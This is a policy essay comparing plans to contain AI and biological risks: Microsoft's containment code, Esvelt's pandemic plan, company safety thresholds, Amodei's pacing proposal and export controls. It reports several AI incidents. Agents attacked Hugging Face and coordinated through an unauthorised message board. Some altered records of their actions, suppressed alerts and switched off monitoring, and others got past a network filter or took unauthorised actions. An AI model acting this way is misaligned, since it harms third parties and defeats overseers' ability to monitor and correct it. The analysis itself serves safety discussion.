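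Suleyman was now writing about containing an individual system rather than a whole technology, but he still wrote that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to work on containment and alignment continuously. (He described alignment as making a system "care" enough about people not to harm them.) He added that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer to how this could be done.

Suleyman proposed building systems that are easier to contain. His "humanist superintelligence" would consist mainly of specialised systems with real restrictions on their autonomy. One example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic software. He reports that it solved up to 85 per cent of the case puzzles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solve about 20 per cent at most. Diagnosis doesn't require renting servers or sending emails, so the system's developer can withhold those tools.

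Specialisation helps less against misuse in biology. A system that only designs viruses for gene therapy could stay within every limit on its autonomy and still help someone make a weapon, because the harmful intent would come from the user.

In a post on X on 7 January 2026, Suleyman argued that the industry was discussing alignment before it had dealt with the more basic problem of containment, according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*. He used "containment" to mean the ability to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce those constraints. He wrote that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely".

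There is a good case for this order, because alignment training can fail without anyone noticing, and a badly aligned system does less damage if it can't reach a network. But limits get harder to enforce as the system gets better at evading them. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Some also tried to alter the record of what they had done. Suleyman uses the case to argue for containment, which he now describes as limiting a system's autonomy, choosing its tools and keeping it inside its intended environment. The case is also evidence of how difficult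 containment is, since the agents had started out in a test environment meant to hold them.

### Microsoft's code of conduct

Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the draft presents the company's models as subordinate, aligned and contained, where "contained" is a property of a model.

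*Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rules. They rank above the policies of the operator (the organisation that deploys a model), which rank above the user's instructions. For example, if a hospital sets up a model only to book appointments, a patient can't talk it into prescribing drugs, and the hospital can't configure it to ignore a shutdown command.

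Two groups of rules are beyond anyone's power to switch off. The Absolute Constraints forbid help with, among other things, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance of civilians. The Human Control Requirements cover the model's own conduct:

- It must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down.
- It must stay within its authorised scope and not start pursuing goals of its own.
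- It must not gain extra access, get around restrictions in its environment or hide its actions from human auditors.
- It must stop autonomous work when its authorisation expires.

If a model can finish a task only by breaking a rule, it must fail the task. Microsoft also bans what the draft calls "neuralese", communication that people cannot understand, whether inside a model or between agents. Suleyman's reason, according to Exame's *O plano da Microsoft para uma IA poderosa* (2026), is that people cannot supervise what they cannot understand.

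Biology therefore appears mainly as a forbidden use, but Microsoft acknowledges that some authorised organisations, including those doing dual-use scientific research, may need capabilities that the normal settings block. Deciding who qualifies is also a problem in export licensing, but here a private company would decide.

Much of this is alignment by Suleyman's own distinction. Help Net Security describes the code as a training manual, and a model that accepts shutdown because it was trained to is an example of alignment. Other measures are containment in the January sense, such as giving a model only the access it needs for a task, monitoring it after release and keeping it off the market if it fails the requirements. Neither kind of measure would reliably survive the theft of a model's weights.

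Microsoft has also begun to design tests. The first set covers 15 behaviours, which the evaluators break into smaller traits and score separately, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). In one scenario, a model has to stop a file transfer without deciding on its own to undo the part it has already completed. The published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft's own model MAI-Thinking-1 generated. They can show what a model writes when told to stop, but they are weaker evidence of what hundreds of agents would do with real tools.

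The code also rejects legal personhood, rights and welfare for AI, and Suleyman's argument is again about control. He told Reuters that teaching Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that it might deserve welfare would make it "a lot harder to turn it off" (Business Standard's *Microsoft AI chief says Claude training risks making AI harder to control* (2026)). In the interview that TecnoAndroid covered, he concedes that this is a hypothesis to test by experiment. Anthropic regards the moral status of its models as uncertain. A spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight (Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026)).

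### What he asks of governments and what Microsoft promises

Suleyman still supports regulation. In September 2026 he told CNBC that regulation is not "a nasty, dangerous word" and compared AI developers' responsibility to carmakers' responsibility for defective vehicles (Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*). The table lists his requests, from the book onwards, alongside the company's commitments.

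| Subject | What Suleyman asks for | What Microsoft commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to release | State licences, stricter for more capable systems | No release of an in-house model that people cannot interrupt, correct and shut down |
| Outside scrutiny | An international audit authority, and disclosure of capabilities to responsible third parties | Independent checks and thresholds based on training compute, in a draft code |
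| Pace | Delay through choke points, and a stop where nobody can align a system | Less generality, autonomy or capability where safety requires it |
| Accountability | Standards bodies, and responsibility for defects | A published code that Microsoft can revise |

Microsoft's AI code of conduct is narrower in scope. It applies only to the MAI models that Microsoft builds itself, although the company has relied on OpenAI's technology for years (Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*). Microsoft had not yet used the code to shape any model when it published the draft. It opened a six-week consultation, planned a revised version by the end of the year and expected to use the code from 2027. Microsoft also states that the code does not replace internal or external safety, legal or governance processes (Infobae's *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta que guiará el desarrollo*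 (2026)).

One of those processes is closer to the book's steps on safety and audits. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft tracks capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. For each capability, staff and outside experts work out who might misuse a model, in what scenario, and what technical obstacles they would face. The results guide red teaming.

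Suleyman has asked for more outside scrutiny than he has promised. In an interview on the day of the code's release, he called for companies to disclose their models' capabilities to third parties. Two days earlier, Anthropic had committed to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that Suleyman saw several obstacles to such arrangements, including finding a neutral evaluator and deciding what the work would involve, and that he declined to say whether Microsoft was part of any coming safety pact.

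The promise to give up capability is the most demanding one, at least on paper. In the code, Microsoft "rejects the race to produce an all-purpose superintelligence that could evade these safeguards", according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*. But the company only aims to join the makers of state-of-the-art models by 2027, so it gives up little by promising not to build a system it can't yet build. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* accepts that Suleyman's concern about safety is genuine, but points out that a company selling office software to businesses needs controllable AI anyway. The promise will really be tested if Microsoft has a model that would sell well but fails the shutdown requirement.

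Suleyman restated the principle to the news outlet Axios on 30 November 2026. "If we can't align it we should not build it," he said, as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026), adding that "we should stop entirely". He also called for more restrictions on AI models and warned that any model able to roam free might harm humanity. He now made alignment the condition for building, though in January he had placed it second. The change may be only loose wording in an interview, but the November condition would rule out a system that its makers can confine but not align, which the January condition would allow.

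Both are rules for the people who build a system, and Microsoft can apply them without anyone's permission, though they don't bind competitors that disagree. In his 2025 essay, Suleyman recognised this as a collective action problem, since developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, and wrote that solving it would require companies and governments to coordinate.

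## Plans ordered by phase or by trigger

Suleyman's ten steps can all start at once. Other plans order their measures and set a condition for moving to the next, such as a working defence against pandemics or a test result showing that a model has become dangerous. These plans differ widely on who should judge whether the condition has been met and act on that judgement.

### Delay, detect, defend

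Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote his plan against deliberate pandemics before anyone had credibly identified a virus likely to start a new one. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) estimated that perhaps 30,000 people had the training to assemble a virus from synthetic DNA. Once someone identified a virus likely to cause a pandemic and published its genome, thousands of people could make it. The threat of punishment might restrain a state or an extremist group with demands, but not the people Esvelt calls zealots, who would want mass death.

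Delay therefore means keeping both the information and the DNA out of reach. Esvelt proposes a treaty, modelled on the nuclear test ban, against the few experiments that can show whether a virus could cause a pandemic. He thinks the treaty could work without catching every violator. Few people would believe a rogue group's claims, because such results are easy to fake. The treaty would only have to stop reputable scientists who hadn't considered misuse. He would also make anyone who discloses such a virus liable for catastrophic damage, at a threshold of, say, ten million deaths, and require research institutions to insure against it. Insurers would then price the risk every year. Screening DNA orders would hold back people who already have a blueprint.

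Esvelt's case against the experiments includes a rough calculation. Nature is thought to hold over a hundred times as many pandemic-capable viruses as there are severe natural pandemics in a century. Any one of them therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of causing a natural pandemic in a century, or about 0.01 per cent a year. Esvelt guesses that a published virus would have a 1 per cent chance each year of deliberate release, which he calls conservative. On those figures, identifying the virus would kill about a hundred people for each one it could save, even if the knowledge allowed perfect prevention of the natural outbreak. If the two kinds of pandemic are equally deadly, identifying the virus would kill more people than it saved unless the yearly risk of misuse were below about 0.01 per cent.

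For detection, Esvelt relies on untargeted sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts can look for anything spreading exponentially without knowing in advance what it is. For defence, he wants respirators for everyone who keeps food, water, power, policing and health care running, more resilient supply chains, and germicidal lights that remove over 90 per cent of pathogens from air and surfaces within seconds. Unlike vaccines, these measures don't depend on which virus is spreading. Esvelt also expects a deliberately released virus to spread faster than anyone could distribute vaccines. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, the follow-up by Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, keeps the protective equipment and the lights and adds rapid research into cures.

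Work on all three parts would start immediately, but the restrictions have a stated purpose and are meant to last only until reliable ways of containing pandemic viruses are available worldwide. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that restriction crowds out resilience. However, no one has the job of declaring the defences ready, and restrictions tend to stay in place when no one is responsible for making that decision.

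Esvelt once followed a similar rule. In 2013 he worked out how to build a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild species over generations. He told nobody until he was confident that the technology favoured defence. A gene drive spreads slowly, sequencing can detect it, and a second gene drive can overwrite it. He and his colleagues reported the first laboratory test only because the overwriting worked. Nobody had to enforce his early silence, because only he knew the secret.

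Suleyman draws on Esvelt's plan, and his step on choke points resembles it most. But Esvelt gives much more detail about what the delay is for, including the germicidal lamps.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign organisation ControlAI, proposes to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It divides the work into three phases.

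- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately adopt laws and set up institutions that stop the development of AI nobody can control. The bans cover certain precursors too, such as AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems able to break out of their environment.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep those controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or because a state or private group defects.
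- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** With the immediate danger held off, researchers develop the science needed to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

Each phase creates the conditions for the next. Scientists can't spend 20 years on a problem if a competitor may make their work irrelevant in two. A national ban is also unlikely to last if a rival country goes ahead, so the first two phases would probably have to overlap almost completely. A government would want to see the international institutions before it banned its most valuable companies' main project.

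The 20 years in ControlAI's plan are far longer than any delay current controls could achieve. Open-weight models lag closed ones by only months, so the plan has to stop development at the leading companies as well as slow the spread of what they build. Banning precursors is a sensible way to do that, because it would be too late to start enforcing a ban on superintelligence once it appeared. But one precursor, the use of AI to improve AI, is now everyday practice, so a law that might have prevented it in 2024 would now have to stop work already under way. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

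The idea has some political support. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence, alongside campaigners for a treaty against it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rival states to threaten each other rather than agree to stop.

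*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the premise that a state would be at the mercy of a rival with sole control of superintelligence, and so has a strong reason to prevent it. If one state makes a bid for dominance, others can spy on the project, sabotage it with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Since every state knows this, none has much to gain by trying. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

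Deterrence does not work on terrorists, who have no data centres to lose, so the second part of the strategy is nonproliferation, which borrows from controls on weapons of mass destruction. Governments have tracked fissile material, restricted the ingredients of chemical weapons and guarded dangerous biological knowledge. The counterparts for AI are tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into models so that they refuse to help with weapons. The comparison with fissile material fits chips much better than weights, because weights are easy to copy. The third part, competitiveness, concerns a state's own strength and includes making AI chips at home, so that a crisis over Taiwan would not cut off the supply.

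The three parts run side by side, and the only real trigger is a rival's attempt at dominance, which is hard to detect. A missile launch is visible from space, but a state would have to infer from intelligence reports that a training run was about to produce something decisive. It could be too suspicious and attack a data centre that was training an ordinary model, or be too relaxed and act after the decisive advantage exists. Nuclear deterrence had some dangerous false alarms even with far clearer signals.

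A state can, however, enforce this design against a rival that never agreed to anything, an advantage most of the other designs lack.

### Safety levels inside companies

Biologists match the precautions in a laboratory to the danger of the organism. At biosafety level 1 they handle harmless microbes on an open bench, and at level 4 they study viruses such as Ebola in sealed rooms, often in suits with their own air supply. In September 2023 Anthropic adapted this scheme for its Responsible Scaling Policy and sorted models into AI Safety Levels. AI Safety Level 2 called for fairly ordinary precautions. AI Safety Level 3, for models that could substantially help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, required stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and against misuse.

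Under a threshold, a company is meant to name a dangerous capability in advance, decide which safeguards that capability would require, and test new models for it. If the tests can't rule the capability out, the safeguards must be in place before release or, for the most dangerous capabilities, before further development. Anthropic applied level 3 this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

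A virologist usually knows which virus she is handling before she starts work, but an AI developer finds out what a model can do by training it and then testing it, and the tests may miss something. This is an important limit to the comparison with biology. Biologists also follow safety levels that government agencies defined, while Anthropic wrote its own.

Until 2026 the policy committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In a talk when the company was still at level 2, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "so far, fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well", according to a transcript by The Singju Post. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If it has such a lead, it still promises to delay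 until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone. Leads in this industry are short, and Anthropic's obligations after a dangerous test result now depend partly on how well its competitors are doing.

Anthropic didn't break its rule. It changed the rule, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. At the Critical level, the April 2025 version required safeguards during development as well as before release, and a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's own post *Path to Astra* and press reports from the time give this sequence for 2026:

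| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run also on hold |
| 28 August | Started the largest run again |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached the Critical level |
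| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests |
| By 25 September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter |

Up to 3 September, the threshold worked roughly as it should. The warning came before the release, OpenAI tightened its controls, and it reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. But OpenAI also set the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it and judged its own safeguards good enough, all within four weeks. The broader pause came later and followed an incident, not the crossing of a threshold. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

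Companies have also built triggers that work in minutes. Fortune (2026) describes new monitoring tools at OpenAI that alert staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes and automatically pause the activity if nobody can resolve the alert in that time. The automatic pause is attractive because it gives executives no chance to argue for carrying on. But it depends on the alert arriving, and in October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. California's attorney general noted this in a lawsuit, which Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) covers.

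Anthropic also set conditions for ending a pause. After Claude models took unauthorised actions in tests, the company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

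### Amodei's three steps

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that safeguards of this kind were no longer enough and that companies had to slow the improvement of the models themselves. One reason was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was his fear that a more capable swarm of agents with the same disposition as the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

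He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers need to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.
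2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

The evaluators come first because a promise to go slowly means little if competitors can't tell whether a company is keeping it. Amodei cites the banking industry, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. He adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order, so the plan is only loosely staged.

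Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed and also promised to adopt embedded evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the call too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). That exception matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the supporters, and reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

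The Chinese newspaper had some grounds for this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He is therefore asking China to help contain AI while the United States restricts its access to the hardware.

### What companies had carried out by December

Anthropic had put much of the first step into practice by mid-October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly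 question without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Esvelt co-founded, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, but it needs permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do. Apollo will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will examine models' internals during training. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

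Apollo's access is much narrower than an employee's. It may look only at models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and talk only to staff OpenAI has selected (Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026)). OpenAI has accepted that it can't withhold something just because it is unfavourable, but it can limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of evaluators and thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading companies signed in September, but concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised. That seems correct on the published terms, though OpenAI describes this as a first phase.

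The second step had barely begun. Antitrust law is one obstacle, because competitors who agree to produce less, or to produce later, may be breaking the law. Felstead (2026) warned of this in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination need government support. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they can still monitor the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

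OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, provided that everyone uses the same text and counts words in the same way. But it doesn't measure danger. Much of what makes an agent capable comes from later training on tasks, which can leave perplexity unchanged or make it worse, so the thresholds would have to depend heavily on the other evaluations.

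On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would make parts of the plan mandatory. One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it can still use the model for security and safety research if it judges this safe. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a first step towards a speed limit.

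Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 successive generations of models a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. A two-week wait makes little difference while each new generation takes months to build. The wait matters more as AI speeds up development, which is the situation Amodei is worried about, but by then 26 generations a year would hardly be a limit.

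Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. The company used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

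The main result on the third step was an agreement between the United States and China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

### Who can enforce a trigger

| Plan | What starts the next stage | Who decides | What happens if a stage fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, Detect, Defend | No formal trigger; restrictions last until defences can contain a new virus | Governments, with research funders, journals and insurers | Detection and protective equipment limit the outbreak, if they are ready |
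| A Narrow Path | Working national bans, then stable international institutions | Governments, then international bodies | The later phases may come too late |
| Superintelligence Strategy | A rival's bid for dominance sets off sabotage | Each state, from its own intelligence | Escalation, possibly to attacks on data centres |
| Company thresholds | A test that cannot rule out a dangerous capability | The company | The company delays, adds safeguards or changes the rule |
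| Amodei's three steps | No set condition; the steps may overlap | Companies, then governments | Companies can continue the first step alone, without a shared limit on pace |

A trigger binds a company only if someone else can enforce it. Otherwise the company decides whether to honor it when the pressure not to is greatest, after the model is finished and the money is spent, with a competitor close behind. Anthropic's rewrite in February is the clearest example. OpenAI's conduct was more reassuring, and it accepted a real sacrifice, but less careful managers could have interpreted the same framework more in the company's favor.

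Embedded evaluators only partly change this. METR can tell the public if Anthropic ignores a threshold, which makes quiet evasion harder, but it can't stop a training run. Companies also choose their own evaluators and might replace one they dislike. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent companies from shopping around.

California is trying to impose consequences from outside. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes in its practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. If the claim about deceptive promises succeeds, published safety commitments will gain some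 legal force. But companies might respond by promising less, and a court that acts months after an attack can't prevent it, as a threshold is meant to.

Defenders of voluntary thresholds say critics expect too much of them at this stage. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to an early version of a software product, which a company releases, tries out and improves. He argues that rigorous risk management could take decades to develop, which is too long given the pace of AI development. He suggests that critics look less at the lack of rigour and more at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. Others add that legislatures can more easily mandate a practice that several companies already follow, even if no company promised to follow it unconditionally.

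This argument has some merit. Anthropic let in embedded evaluators without waiting for the legal requirement that Amodei wanted, and OpenAI followed with at least a weaker version. But frequent revision is a poor test of quality unless someone also checks whether the revisions strengthen or weaken the plan, and in February Anthropic weakened its most demanding promise. Turning a practice into law doesn't guarantee quality either. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but asks who would decide whether a report was good enough, since a company could easily meet the letter of such a rule.

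A second defence is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. This is a serious argument against unilateral pauses and also the best argument for outside enforcement, because a company does not fall behind by being cautious if the same rule binds every competitor. Amodei's proposed law would let authorities block the training or release of a model that does not meet safety standards. OpenAI wants shared standards for a similar reason.

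So far, voluntary triggers have produced filters, staff transfers, restricted releases and delays of several weeks. None is known to have held a leading company back for a year. Anthropic faces a modest test in January. It has promised to postpone its next training run again if its security and alignment work isn't good enough. METR will be on site and free to disagree, but Anthropic will make the decision.

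## How control lists and export licences work

A company can change its own safety policy but not an export law. Once a government puts an item on its control list, anyone who wants to send it abroad must first get permission or risk prosecution. Plans that call for controls on chips, model weights or DNA synthesisers mostly borrow this method, usually without explaining it in much detail.

A fermenter is a useful example to follow through the system. It is a closed tank that keeps microbes or cells at the right temperature, acidity and oxygen level while they multiply. Vaccine makers need fermenters, but a state would also need them to produce large amounts of anthrax.

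### How an item gets onto a list

The Australia Group keeps five common lists, which cover the ingredients of chemical weapons, equipment and facilities for making chemicals, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes the bodies that maintain them. Government scientists discuss developments in a standing group on new and evolving technologies. Licensing and policy officials meet to decide on proposed changes to the lists by consensus, usually without needing approval from the annual plenary. Between meetings, the group can also adopt a change by silence, meaning it passes if no member objects before a deadline.

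The experts who draw up a control list have to find measurable properties that separate the worrying version of a product from the ordinary one. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters with a total internal volume of at least 20 litres that can grow micro-organisms, or live cells for making viruses or toxins, without spreading aerosols. Volume limits how much the user can grow at once. The aerosol condition presumably matters because staff could breathe in a dangerous microbe that escaped from the tank. An exporter can check both properties against the manufacturer's data sheet.

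Fermenters under 20 litres are not on the control list, even if a buyer orders thirty 15-litre tanks that hold 450 litres in total. The group therefore asks governments to alert industry to these smaller fermenters, "with special emphasis on aggregate orders" and on designs for combined systems.

### From common list to national law

These lists do not bind exporters until governments copy them into law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this by amending the Commerce Control List, part of the Export Administration Regulations. In the European Union, the Commission amends Annex I to Regulation 2021/821, which applies in every member state. Fermenters have the code 2B352 on both the US and EU lists. The first 2 stands for materials processing, the B for production equipment and the 3 for an Australia Group item.

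Copying the group's decisions into national rules takes from a few months to more than a year. *Commerce Control List* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on software for DNA synthesisers, came out in October 2021, about five months after the group agreed the change. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) carried over the group's 2023 decisions only on 23 December 2024.

The EU can also be slow to update its list. By 1 October 2025 the Australia Group's list covered automated synthesisers that make DNA or RNA chains longer than 500 bases (the letters of the genetic code). The EU kept its threshold at 1,500 bases until 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). For more than 13 months, the EU's list therefore left out a machine that made chains of 1,000 bases, which the Australia Group's list covered.

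Part of the delay in updating the EU's control list, Annex I, is deliberate. The Commission adopts a new version about once a year, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have two months to object, with a possible extension of two more. National authorities still grant the licences, so EU exporters face one list but 27 licensing systems. American law reaches further in one respect, because it still applies to American goods after they have left the country. For example, a German dealer who resells an American fermenter to a third country may need a licence from the US government.

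### Applying for a licence

Suppose an EU manufacturer gets an order for one 30-litre fermenter. Its export manager first compares the fermenter's specifications with Annex I and finds that they match. If the buyer is in Japan, she may be able to ship it under EU001, a standing authorisation for eligible goods going to nine close partners, including Britain and the United States. For most other destinations, she needs an individual licence from her national authority and has to document who will use the fermenter and for what.

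The officials then judge the sale. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) give them a list of factors, among them:

- whether the stated use makes sense for this buyer
- whether the buyer has diverted goods before, or another government has refused it a licence
- whether any broker can supply an authenticated certificate naming the importer and the final user
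- how good the export controls are in the recipient country and in any country on the way
- whether the item might reach terrorists

An established vaccine company with a suitable laboratory should pass easily, but a trading firm that can't name the final user should not. Officials must refuse the licence if they judge that the fermenter is meant for a weapons programme or that the risk of diversion is significant. Before approving the export, they must also be satisfied that the buyer won't re-export the fermenter, that the buyer's government would control a re-export under the same guidelines, or that the buyer will ask for their consent first.

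A licence requirement lets governments check buyers without banning sales, and Australia Group members refuse few applications. When a member refuses one, it tells the others. Under the group's no-undercut policy, a second member that receives an essentially identical order for the same buyer must consult the first before granting a licence. It may still approve the sale afterwards, because each government keeps the final decision.

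Under the guidelines, an exporter also can't avoid control by hiding a listed component inside an unlisted machine if the component is the machine's principal element and easy to remove. A company can't justify selling a complete plant of any size designed to make a weapons agent by pointing out that each part is harmless.

### Catch-all rules

No list can name everything that a weapons programme might buy. Catch-all rules fill part of the gap by requiring a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use. An exporter needs a licence once the authorities tell her that an item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. If she is already aware of such a purpose, she must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

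The thirty small fermenters would come under control this way if someone knew or suspected what they were for. An exporter who asks few questions may never learn the intended use, so the rule relies heavily on intelligence services. The rule is also weaker between countries, because the no-undercut policy does not cover catch-all refusals. The Australia Group only encourages its members to share information about these refusals, so a buyer refused by one member can try another that has not been told.

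With a rule based on use, officials regulating AI and biology don't need to predict which model or machine will be dangerous, or set a numerical threshold for it. But the rule depends on the exporter dealing with a particular customer, and a developer who posts a model's weights for anyone to download has no particular customer.

### The Australia Group's biological controls

The Australia Group began with chemicals because a United Nations investigation of the Iran–Iraq war had traced ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons to Western suppliers. A scandal over Western companies that helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta led members to tighten their controls in the late 1980s. They extended the controls to biological weapons in 1991 and later added production equipment, software and measures against terrorists.

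The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) names 57 viruses or groups of viruses, as well as bacteria, toxins and two fungi. Members removed one virus in March 2026. The controls apply to a listed pathogen whether it is natural, modified or synthetic, but not to licensed vaccines.

The list also covers genetic elements, including whole genomes, single genes and the small rings of DNA that researchers use to move genes between organisms. It covers any gene specific to a listed virus, even if the gene is harmless on its own. A gene from a bacterium or fungus counts only if it is a significant hazard or could "endow or enhance pathogenicity". The group defines the quoted phrase as making an organism more usable for deliberately causing disease or death, for example by helping it spread, infect new hosts or resist medicines.

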